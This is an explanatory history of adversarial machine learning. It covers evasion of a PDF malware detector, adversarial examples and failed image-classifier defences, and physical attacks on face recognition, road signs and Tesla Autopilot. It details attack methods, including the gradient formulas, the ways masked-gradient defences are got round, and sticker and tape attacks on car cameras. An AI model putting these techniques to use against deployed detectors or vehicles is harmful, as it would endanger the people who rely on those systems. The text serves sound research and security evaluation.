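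Šrndić and Laskov altered real PDF files instead of lists of keyword counts. A PDF reader starts at the end of a file, finds the location of a table of objects there, and jumps to that table. The detector PDFrate instead searched the raw bytes from beginning to end. Šrndić and Laskov inserted extra text in a gap that PDF readers skip, so PDFrate counted the text while the malware worked as before. They confirmed with Wepawet, another analysis service, that every altered file was still malicious. They could change 68 of PDFrate's 202 features, 33 of which they could only increase.

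The gradient attack needs a score that changes smoothly, which PDFrate's vote among decision trees doesn't provide. Šrndić and Laskov therefore trained an SVM as a substitute. In the hardest setting for the attacker, they knew many of the features but didn't use PDFrate's training data or algorithm, and trained the substitute on files they had collected themselves. The substitute was only 61% accurate on PDFrate's training data, but the attack still lowered the median score of 100 malicious files from 100% to about 33%. When they used PDFrate's training data, which were publicly available, the median fell to 29%.

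A simpler attack altered malware to match the features of a harmless file as closely as possible. It tried 30 harmless files for each piece of malware and kept the version that did best against the attacker's own model. PDFrate gave the altered files a median score of 42% when the attacker knew only the features, and 28% when the attacker also had the training data and the algorithm. PDFrate set no threshold for calling a file malicious, but a threshold of 50% would have let through at least three quarters of the altered files in every test except the one where the attacker knew only the features.

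An attacker who tests only on a local copy of a detector can misjudge how well the attack will work on the original. When Šrndić and Laskov built a copy with PDFrate's algorithm but their own training data, the altered files had a median score of 18% on the copy and 37% on PDFrate. When they used PDFrate's training data, the two medians were almost identical.

The 2013 attack thus worked outside the laboratory, and with worse data than in the original experiment. Šrndić and Laskov varied what the attacker knew but not how much the attacker could change, so their study did not produce a security evaluation curve. They also tested only one system, which they chose partly because its developers had documented it well and did not retrain it regularly. Anyone who knew to look for the inserted text could easily detect it.

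Smutz and Stavrou considered evasion when they designed PDFrate. They expected an attacker to give the six most important features random values typical of harmless files, and found that altering some of the training malware in the same way stopped this attack. Šrndić and Laskov repeated the test and got the same result, but detection fell below 10% against their own copying attack. Adding examples of the copying attack to the training data restored detection, so the defence helps when the designer anticipates the attack.

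The attack that Smutz and Stavrou expected also proved largely harmless in practice. They had simulated it by changing the feature values directly, but the features of a real PDF depend on one another. For instance, adding text to a file changes the relative position of everything in it. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to produce real files with the required values, unintended changes to other features mostly defeated the attack.

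Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowing the features helped the attacker more than knowing the training data or the algorithm. They discussed several defenses. If the features are only side effects of malware, the designer may have to hide enough of them to hinder attackers. The designer can instead choose features closer to the harmful code itself, such as short sequences of its bytes, which are harder to change without breaking the code. The designer can also spread the decision evenly over many features, so that changing a few has little effect, or combine several different classifiers. Hiding features conflicts with the Cagliari group's advice to assume that the attacker knows them. PDFrate's developers had left 67 of the 202 features undocumented, and the attacks succeeded without them.

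## Image classifiers and the defences that failed retesting, 2013 to 2020

Spammers and malware writers leave traces, such as a row of good words under an advertisement or many copies of one keyword in a PDF file. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that image classifiers can fail because of changes to an image that people cannot see. They studied deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple calculations and had recently become the best programs for recognising objects in photographs.

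For a photograph x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f assign that label:

minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel of the altered image between 0 and 1. A deep network is too complicated for an exact solution, so they used an approximate search that follows the gradient. It found a barely visible change for every image they tried. In one series, they altered photographs until AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled each of them an ostrich. The changes averaged 0.65% of the pixel range.

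Random noise did far less harm than deliberately chosen changes. In a test on handwritten digits, the classifier still got about half the images right after heavy random noise had made them hardly readable to people. Chosen changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

The altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Digits altered to fool one network caused a 20% error rate in a smaller one, while digits altered to fool the smaller network caused an error rate of only 7% in the larger. Some images fooled networks trained on entirely different images. An attacker could therefore prepare an attack on a substitute network and then use it on the real target, as Biggio and colleagues had done that year with PDF detectors.

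The finding drew far more attention than the earlier work on spam and malware. Carlini and colleagues link the growth of the field to the wider use of machine learning. The subject probably mattered too, because many people hoped that deep networks had learned what a car or a dog looks like, whereas nobody had thought that a spam filter adding up word weights understood email. Anyone could also see that the two photographs looked the same.

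### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a much faster attack. In the notation used earlier, the attack is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel's value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The attack changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss.

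For example, a classifier for three-pixel images might multiply the pixels by 4, −3 and 2, add the results, subtract 0.8 and report a cat if the total is positive. An image with pixels 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 scores 2.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.6, so the classifier reports a cat. For a picture of a cat, the loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of the loss gradient are −1, +1 and −1. Moving each pixel by ε = 0.1 in those directions gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The score is now 1.6 − 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the classifier no longer reports a cat. Of the eight ways to move every pixel up or down by 0.1, only this one changes the result.

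The score fell by 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2) = 0.9. In general, it falls by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If their weights had the same average size as in the example, changing each number by about 0.0001 would lower the score by 0.9. A change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

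Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks share this weakness because designers build them to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. For a truly linear classifier, the formula gives the most damaging change possible within ε. The attack raised one linear classifier's error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The ε used was 0.25, which is large, but people can still read such digits easily. For a neural network, the formula is only an approximation, but it still made one network misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

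### Adversarial training

The attack was fast enough to use during training, so Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of ordinary digits and digits altered to fool its current version, a method called adversarial training. The network's error rate on altered digits was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without this training. Training on randomly altered digits hardly helped.

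However, both figures come from a single-step attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was designed for speed, not to find the best possible change. A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so one long step can go in a poor direction. An iterated attack takes many short steps, as the 2013 attack on PDF detectors did. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the attack brings it back to that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard version, often starts from a random point within the limit.

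Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula. They choose the model's weights θ to

minimise E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over every allowed change δ.

The attacker solves the problem inside the brackets by finding the change that causes the greatest loss. The developer solves the outer problem by adjusting the weights so that even this loss is small. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images with PGD, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly.

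If the maximum loss is small, no allowed attack can do much damage, but PGD may fail to find that maximum. To find out how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were all close together. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would find a much higher loss, but acknowledged that a few isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

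Their best model for digits classified 89% of attacked images correctly. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of objects, classified 46% of attacked images correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers reached about 95% on unaltered photographs. They invited other researchers to attack both models. Many of the defences published over the next three years claimed to exceed 46%.

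### Ten detectors

Because altered images were so hard to classify correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from seven papers. Some detectors used a second neural network, and others ran statistical tests on the pixels or on values inside the classifier.

The detectors' original tests had relied heavily on weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner used the stronger iterated attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than reported, even when the attacker didn't know there was a detector. One detector had caught 99% of images altered by simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of unaltered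 images.

Carlini and Wagner then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. If a classifier has ten classes, the attacker can treat "detected" as an eleventh and search for a change to the image that produces the desired label without being detected. Attacks tailored in this way defeated all ten detectors. Five gave no additional protection, three gave very little, and the other two made a real difference only on simple datasets.

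Another common mistake was testing only on handwritten digits. One detector found a statistical difference between natural and altered images because the attacks had slightly brightened the border, which is almost always black in a digit image. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The most resistant detector ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered images. If they had stopped there, their adaptive test would have appeared to confirm the defence. They found that their formula was poorly suited to the search, so they attacked many fixed versions of the classifier at once, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.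 Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors not completely broken.

They had to rebuild most of the detectors themselves, because the inventors of seven had not released their code, even on request.

### Masked gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to attacks that follow it, even though the classifier is still easy to fool. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel with the value 0.52 leaves the rounded value at 0.5, so the score does not change. The gradient is therefore zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. But raising the pixel to 0.56 changes the rounded value to 0.6, and the classifier that receives the rounded image is as easy to fool as before. The flat regions that had stopped the simplest attack on neural-network PDF detectors in 2013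 had a similar effect.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR, all claimed to have white-box robustness. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. Some used steps like rounding, which have no useful gradient. Others changed the image or the network at random, so the gradient differed each time. Others used such long calculations that the gradient vanished or became enormous.

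Attackers can get around each of these tricks. If a defence rounds the image, the attacker runs the real defence but calculates the gradient as if there were no rounding. This makes the gradient slightly wrong at each step, but the attack still works over many steps. If a defence makes random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it uses a long calculation, the attacker can substitute a simpler function when working out the gradient. Six of the seven defences failed completely, and the attack on the seventh succeeded 45% of the time.

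One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its inventors had considered an attack on all the random variations but dismissed it as computationally impossible. They reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. A later attack that averaged the gradient over the variations reduced accuracy to zero.

Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, which fell to 30% in the retest. This was worse than adversarial training alone, because the model had trained against an attack too weak to prepare it for a stronger one. The original results had already suggested a problem, since images altered to fool a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

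This kind of check works for any defence. An attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less, and many small steps should work at least as well as one large step. Allowing larger changes to the image should help the attacker, and with no limit on the changes, the attack should succeed on every image. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. If any of these expectations fails, the attack is probably flawed.

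Two of the nine defences, both using forms of adversarial training, did not mask gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for them. They measured 47% accuracy under attack for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. Their study left out two other defences with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

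Almost none of the defences that Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017 had been tested by their inventors against adaptive attacks. By 2018 about a third of defences had been tested this way, and by 2020 nearly all new ones were. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to represent different ideas, and their attacks weakened all of them.

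They needed no new techniques. The defences' inventors had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without considering how their own differed. In other cases, the attack was aimed at a goal other than defeating the defence, so even a perfect search would have failed.

One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Its inventors designed it to make the output change abruptly, so that attackers could not use the gradient. They argued that the best remaining attack was to find images that fooled a separately trained copy and try them on the original. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such transferred attacks are often weak. They instead smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image, and accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%.

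A second defence, based on error-correcting codes, trained several classifiers on different yes-or-no questions and compared their combined answers with a code for each class. The program also performed unnecessary operations that introduced numerical errors and spoiled the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations, chose a better loss and repeated the attack from several starting points, which reduced accuracy from 57% to under 5%. The originally reported accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5 had also been a clue that the defence was poorly tested. At that setting, an attacker can change each pixel by up to half its range, which is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey square, and no classifier can sort identical squares into ten classes with more than about 10% accuracy.

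One detector added noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores changed, with a reported detection rate of 71.4%. Its inventors had tried to attack it by making altered images withstand noise, but their attack also made the classifier suspiciously confident about those images. Tramèr and colleagues instead matched each altered image's scores to those of a genuine image from another class. The final version of their attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

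The following results all concern CIFAR-10, with changes of up to about 8/255, or 3% of the range, in each pixel value:

| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after retest |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which tries to clean the image first | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
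| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | 46% | 47% |

Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the inventors of all thirteen defences. All but one group replied, and those who did accepted that the attacks worked. Some of the underlying ideas may still add robustness in another form, but their inventors have yet to show this against a strong attack. A similar retest of language-model defences in 2025 had much the same outcome.

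### Guidelines and a standard attack

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist for people who propose defences. It includes stating a threat model, testing against an adaptive attack, trying several different kinds of attack, and showing how often attacks succeed as the permitted change to the image grows. They also rejected tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included such tests in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against an uninformed attacker. Others had since cited that paper to justify testing this way, and the two regretted not having made their purpose clear.

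Researchers did not always answer the checklist properly. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which proposes a defence, goes through the items one by one. Under "State a precise threat model", it lists features that the defence lacks, such as a detector or masked gradients, instead of stating what the attacker knows or may change.

Researchers also needed a common test for defences, because inventors had used different attacks and their results were not comparable. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the tester does not need to tune. The set includes both white-box and black-box attacks, so it can catch some defences that merely mask gradients.

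Combining the results of several attacks gives a stricter test than reporting only the most successful one. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 30 out of 100, and another fools it on images 21 to 50. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, but an attacker can try both on every image, so the robust accuracy is at most 50%.

RobustBench, a public table of defended image classifiers, tests every entry with AutoAttack's four attacks. This is in some tension with Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If everyone tests with the same four attacks, researchers may develop defences that stop only those four. RobustBench therefore restricts which kinds of defence may enter and accepts better attacks and adaptive tests from outsiders.

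*VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models published between 2018 and 2024 in the main CIFAR-10 table. *Auto-ART* (2026) used ten of them in its experiments, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. Some other models in the table score higher. The best defences have therefore gained at least 24 percentage points in robust accuracy since 2017, but an attacker can still fool them on a substantial share of small photographs with changes of 3% per pixel value.

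Almost all this progress builds on adversarial training. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), this method scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered images and does not protect against kinds of change not included in the training. The paper finds no defence for the systems now in use that is at once scalable, provably secure and robust in practice.

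### Certified bounds

Some defences come with a proof, called a certificate, that no change to a given image up to a stated size will alter the classifier's answer. For example, the three-pixel classifier above gave its image a score of 0.6, and changing each pixel by at most ε can lower that score by at most 9ε. The answer therefore cannot change if ε is below 0.6/9, or about 0.067.

The exact limit is very hard to calculate for a deep network, so researchers usually prove a cautious bound, and an image without a certificate may still be safe. A model's robust accuracy is therefore at least the share of images it classifies correctly with a certificate, and at most the share it still classifies correctly under attack. If a model correctly classifies 40% of a test set with certificates and withstands attacks on 60%, its robust accuracy on that set is between 40% and 60%.

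A certificate applies only to the kind and size of change in the proof. If the proof limits how far each pixel value may move, it may not cover a small rotation, because rotating an image can change many pixels by a large amount. A certificate also guarantees only that nearby images get the same answer, not that the answer is correct. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes how Ghiasi and colleagues exploited this to break certified defences with the Shadow Attack. They made changes that were larger than the certificate covered but still hard to notice, so that the classifier gave a wrong answer and a certificate for it. The proof remained correct, but a user who took the certificate as a sign that the image was untouched would be misled.

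### Whether tiny changes matter

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that attacks limited to tiny pixel changes do not represent the threats real systems face. Someone trying to get a forbidden photograph past a content filter can crop it, mirror it or put a border around it. The picture has to remain recognisable, but nobody will compare it with the original pixel by pixel.

Carlini and colleagues defend the restriction as a minimal test, since a model that fails it should also fail against realistic attackers. This is a good reason to take a failure seriously, but it gives little reason to trust a model that passes, especially as adversarial training protects poorly against changes it did not include. For example, a classifier with 70% robust accuracy on RobustBench might do much worse when someone physically alters the object in the image.

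The argument also assumes that a realistic attacker can do everything the test attacker can. That holds for someone who uploads an image file and can set every pixel. It is less clear for someone trying to fool a camera, because distance, viewing angle and lighting change the image before it reaches the classifier and may erase a pattern of tiny changes.

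## Road signs and vehicles: attacks in the physical world, 2016 to 2025

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether altered images still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them. They printed ordinary and altered images on an office printer, took pictures of the pages with a phone and fed the cropped pictures to Inception v3, a network for recognising objects. The attacker knew the network but made no allowance for the printer or the camera. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen images, and no pixel value changed by more than 16 out of 255:

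| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of ordinary prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign method) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many small steps away from the correct label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many small steps toward the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that worked best on the image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues think that iterated attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. The test conditions favoured the attacker, because the camera pointed almost straight at the page in normal indoor light. In a later test on six photographs, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) found that printing made both one-step and iterated attacks ineffective. Attacks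 that took the printer and camera into account often reduced accuracy to zero.

### Eyeglass frames

Someone trying to fool a face-recognition camera can't edit the image directly, but can change what the camera sees by wearing something. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first altered whole faces in image files. Changing each pixel by 1.7 on average was enough to fool the system, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 on the same scale. They therefore made much larger changes and confined them to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image.

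The researchers searched for one pattern that worked across a set of photos of the wearer, moving and tilting the frames slightly at each step. The search also penalised abrupt colour changes and colours the printer could not reproduce. Printing a pair of frames cost about $0.22.

Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. When they wanted only to avoid recognition, they succeeded in 80% to 100% of the images. Each also tried to pass as one randomly chosen person on each network. Four of these six attempts worked in 88% to 100% of the images and the other two in about 16%. When the researchers required a minimum confidence before accepting a match, the two weaker attempts never succeeded and one of the stronger ones fell from 88% to 48%.

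The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without exterior windows and kept a neutral expression. These conditions resemble those at an indoor checkpoint, but a car approaches a road sign from far away and in any light.

### The stop-sign dispute

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (July 2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that changes in distance and angle would defeat such attacks on the road. They altered photos of stop signs to hide them from YOLO, a detector (a program that finds and labels objects in a scene). They printed the signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres for a full-size sign. At 0.5 metres, an iterated attack reduced the share of signs that YOLO found from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the attack had almost no effect, with YOLO finding 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the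 ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues also attached larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it with a camera on the windscreen. The altered signs rarely caused errors. In one run, YOLO misclassified the sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They expected a car to take a majority vote over successive frames, so a few errors would not change the result. They wrote that adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

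One of their own attacks was an exception. It used a coarser pattern against a sign classifier and did more damage at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. The researchers also acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was inefficient because it also targeted irrelevant parts of the model's output. More importantly, they had used attacks designed for a single fixed image, which were poorly suited to a moving camera.

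### Optimising over viewpoints

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, designed a suitable attack, which they called expectation over transformation. The attacker first chooses a range of conditions, such as distances, angles and lighting. A transformation t turns the altered object x′ into the picture that the camera would take under one of these conditions. The attacker then looks for the x′ that will

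maximise E[ log P(z | t(x′)) − λ · D(t(x′), t(x)) ],

where E is the average over the chosen conditions, P is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's label z, and D measures how different the altered object looks from the original. A larger λ makes the change less visible. The program follows the gradient averaged over randomly drawn conditions, the same method that later defeated randomised image defences.

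Suppose pattern A makes the classifier assign the wrong label a probability of 0.99 at 5 metres, 0.05 at 10 and 0.01 at 20, while pattern B produces probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. An attacker who considered only the view at 5 metres would choose A. The average logarithm over the three distances is about −2.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so an attacker using expectation over transformation would choose B, which works at all three.

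Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle and a baseball so that a classifier would label the turtle a rifle and the baseball an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photos and a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 photos and a baseball in ten.

So an attack can work across a wide range of angles and lighting. But it isn't guaranteed to work outside the chosen range, and a wider range usually requires a more visible change. The simulations used to make the two objects varied the distance to the camera by only a fifth, far less than it changes when a car drives up to a sign. The test also used a classifier, which doesn't have to find the object first.

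### Stickers on a real stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to road signs. They combined simulated changes with photos of real signs taken under different conditions, because simulation can miss physical effects. They limited the pattern to black and white stickers that looked like graffiti, and penalised colours that would not print accurately.

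The researchers trained two sign classifiers, one on 17 common American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added. The attacker had full knowledge of both networks. In stationary tests, the researchers put stickers on a stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They counted a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the attacker's chosen label and correctly classified an unaltered sign from the same position. The first classifier labeled the stop sign as a speed limit of 45 in all 15 cases, though sometimes by a narrow margin. The second labeled it as a speed limit of 80 in 12 cases. Another sticker design, with the words "love" and "hate", succeeded in 10 of 15 cases against the first classifier.

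For the moving test, they fixed a phone to a car, filmed while driving straight toward the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The stickers caused the intended error in 84.8% of frames with the first classifier and 87.5% with the second. A poster covering the whole sign caused it in every frame with the first classifier.

The phone only recorded video, and no car's driving depended on the results. The researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand before classifying it. When they used less exact, partly random crops, the first classifier gave the intended label to 70% of images on average and the second to 60%, although most of the remaining images were also misclassified. They did not test curves, higher speeds or attacks made without knowledge of the network.

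### Classifiers and detectors

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on photos and videos from an early version of the sticker study (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones.

"Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs" (2017) argued that attacking a sign classifier posed no particular threat, because no car receives neatly cropped pictures of signs. Cropping a sign closely and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which the attack was supposed to withstand. A detector has to place its own box around the sign and rarely places it exactly, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position each time. A detector such as YOLO can also use the sign's surroundings.

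The objection to the cropping was fair. But the stickers had been made for other networks, so their failure against YOLO showed only that they did not transfer to it. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on a detector.

Both sides of the dispute produced a physical attack on object detectors within two months. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented physical objects that fooled detectors, although the objects needed large changes. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues reported that they could make YOLO miss or mislabel a stop sign. The following spring, *ShapeShifter* (2018) adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN and fooled it consistently in drive-by tests. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), stickers fooled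 a newer version of YOLO in 85% of video frames in a laboratory and 63.5% outdoors.

Lu and colleagues were right that the early attacks did not work on detectors, and their doubts led to better tests. Their suggestion that the problem might not matter in practice lost much of its support within a year, at least for detectors tested on their own, but it was still unclear whether an attack would make a car drive through a stop sign.

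### Tests on commercial cars

Researchers soon began attacking systems that people could buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs, designed without knowledge of the network, consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, and describes this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

In March 2019 Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*. The team tested a Tesla Model S with software version 2018.6.1. Stickers on the road led Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to steer the car into the oncoming lane. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the team had full access to the Autopilot computer. Preparing the attack therefore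 relied on extensive access to the car's systems, even though the final attack changed only the road.

Keen had first found Autopilot's lane recognition to be robust. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* explains that Autopilot's ability to follow broken or partly hidden lines apparently made it more sensitive to false ones, so three small stickers were enough to mislead it. In a test with worn markings, the same ability would have been a strength. *Too Good to Be Safe*, a later study by Jing, Tang and colleagues, including several Keen researchers, also used unobtrusive markings to make a Model S detect a lane that did not exist.

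Tesla replied that the researchers had altered the car's surroundings, and The Drive noted that drivers still had to step in when Autopilot made a mistake. The Register (2019) reported that Tesla had apparently patched the security flaws Keen found, which had also let the team steer the car with a gamepad. It is less clear whether Tesla changed how Autopilot handled false lane markings. Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* considered the attack outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. Anyone can put stickers on a road, however, so this disagreement about the threat model is a poor reason to ignore the result.

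*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee, describes tests on a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X with the EyeQ3 camera system from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. The researchers used a piece of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35-mile-per-hour sign, and the camera read the sign as 85. Fortune (2020) reported that cruise control then accelerated the car until the driver intervened.

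McAfee had informed Tesla of the attack in September 2019 and Mobileye in October. Both companies thanked the researchers but announced no plans to fix the existing system. Mobileye said newer versions handled such signs, and Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* confirms that McAfee could not repeat the attack on Mobileye's latest camera. The newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye's technology. Older cars remained vulnerable, though McAfee did not consider this a serious risk to motorists.

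### Signs that stay in memory

A car rarely acts on a single video frame. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, makes attacks harder but does not stop carefully designed ones. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested attacks on commercial cars in what it describes as the first large-scale measurement of its kind. Some attacks from the academic literature succeeded every time against particular functions of particular systems, but they did not work reliably on other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

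The study identifies "spatial memorization", a common design in commercial systems, as one likely reason. In a simple version, the car remembers a sign and its location after recognising it once, so an attack meant to hide a stop sign must work in every frame. An attack that hides the sign in 95% of frames has about a 13% chance of hiding it in 40 frames in a row, if errors in different frames are independent. Real frames resemble one another, so the true chance could be much higher, but the 95% figure alone is not enough to predict whether the car will stop.

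Memory can also help the attacker. If the simple system accepts a sign after one reading, a fake sign that works in only 5% of frames has about an 87% chance of being accepted within 40 frames. Under the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2017, the same fake sign would almost certainly fail, but the attack that hides a sign in 95% of frames would almost certainly succeed. The NDSS study therefore introduced new measures of success that account for memory.

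### From the component to the car

A component test can reveal a weakness and help an engineer repair it. To estimate how likely an accident is, the tester also needs to know how the rest of the car responds to an error. In McAfee's test, the misread number became dangerous because cruise control acted on it. A car that compared the sign with a map might have rejected a limit of 85. In a statement archived in News Sniffer's *Hackers trick Tesla into breaking speed limit by 50mph*, Mobileye similarly said that autonomous vehicles will also use crowdsourced maps.

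Such a check reduces the risk less than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose stickers hide a stop sign from the camera on half of all approaches, and the map lacks one stop sign in ten. The car would miss a randomly chosen sign 5% of the time. But an attacker can look for a newly installed sign that is not yet on the map, which the car would miss 50% of the time.

Press reports have sometimes overlooked the difference between fooling a component and fooling a car. The archived article also states that Dawn Song, one of the researchers behind the sticker study, tricked a Tesla into reading a stop sign as a 45-mile-per-hour limit. The published study used a phone camera and a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) still described adversarial examples as a huge risk to automated driving.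 The tests on commercial cars support the narrower claim that some attacks work very reliably on some functions of some cars.

Testing a complete car includes the memory, the map and the controls, but the result applies only to that car's hardware and software. McAfee's tape worked on one generation of camera and failed on a later one. A software change after a test may remove the weakness or introduce another, so the car needs to be tested again.

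## Shared attack catalogues and standards, 2018 to 2026

Most companies that use machine learning have no research group to attack their models. To learn how such companies protect themselves, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person in charge of security at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said the main worries were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

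According to the paper, almost nine in ten of the organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models. The introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, but the detailed results give 22 of 25 because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily.

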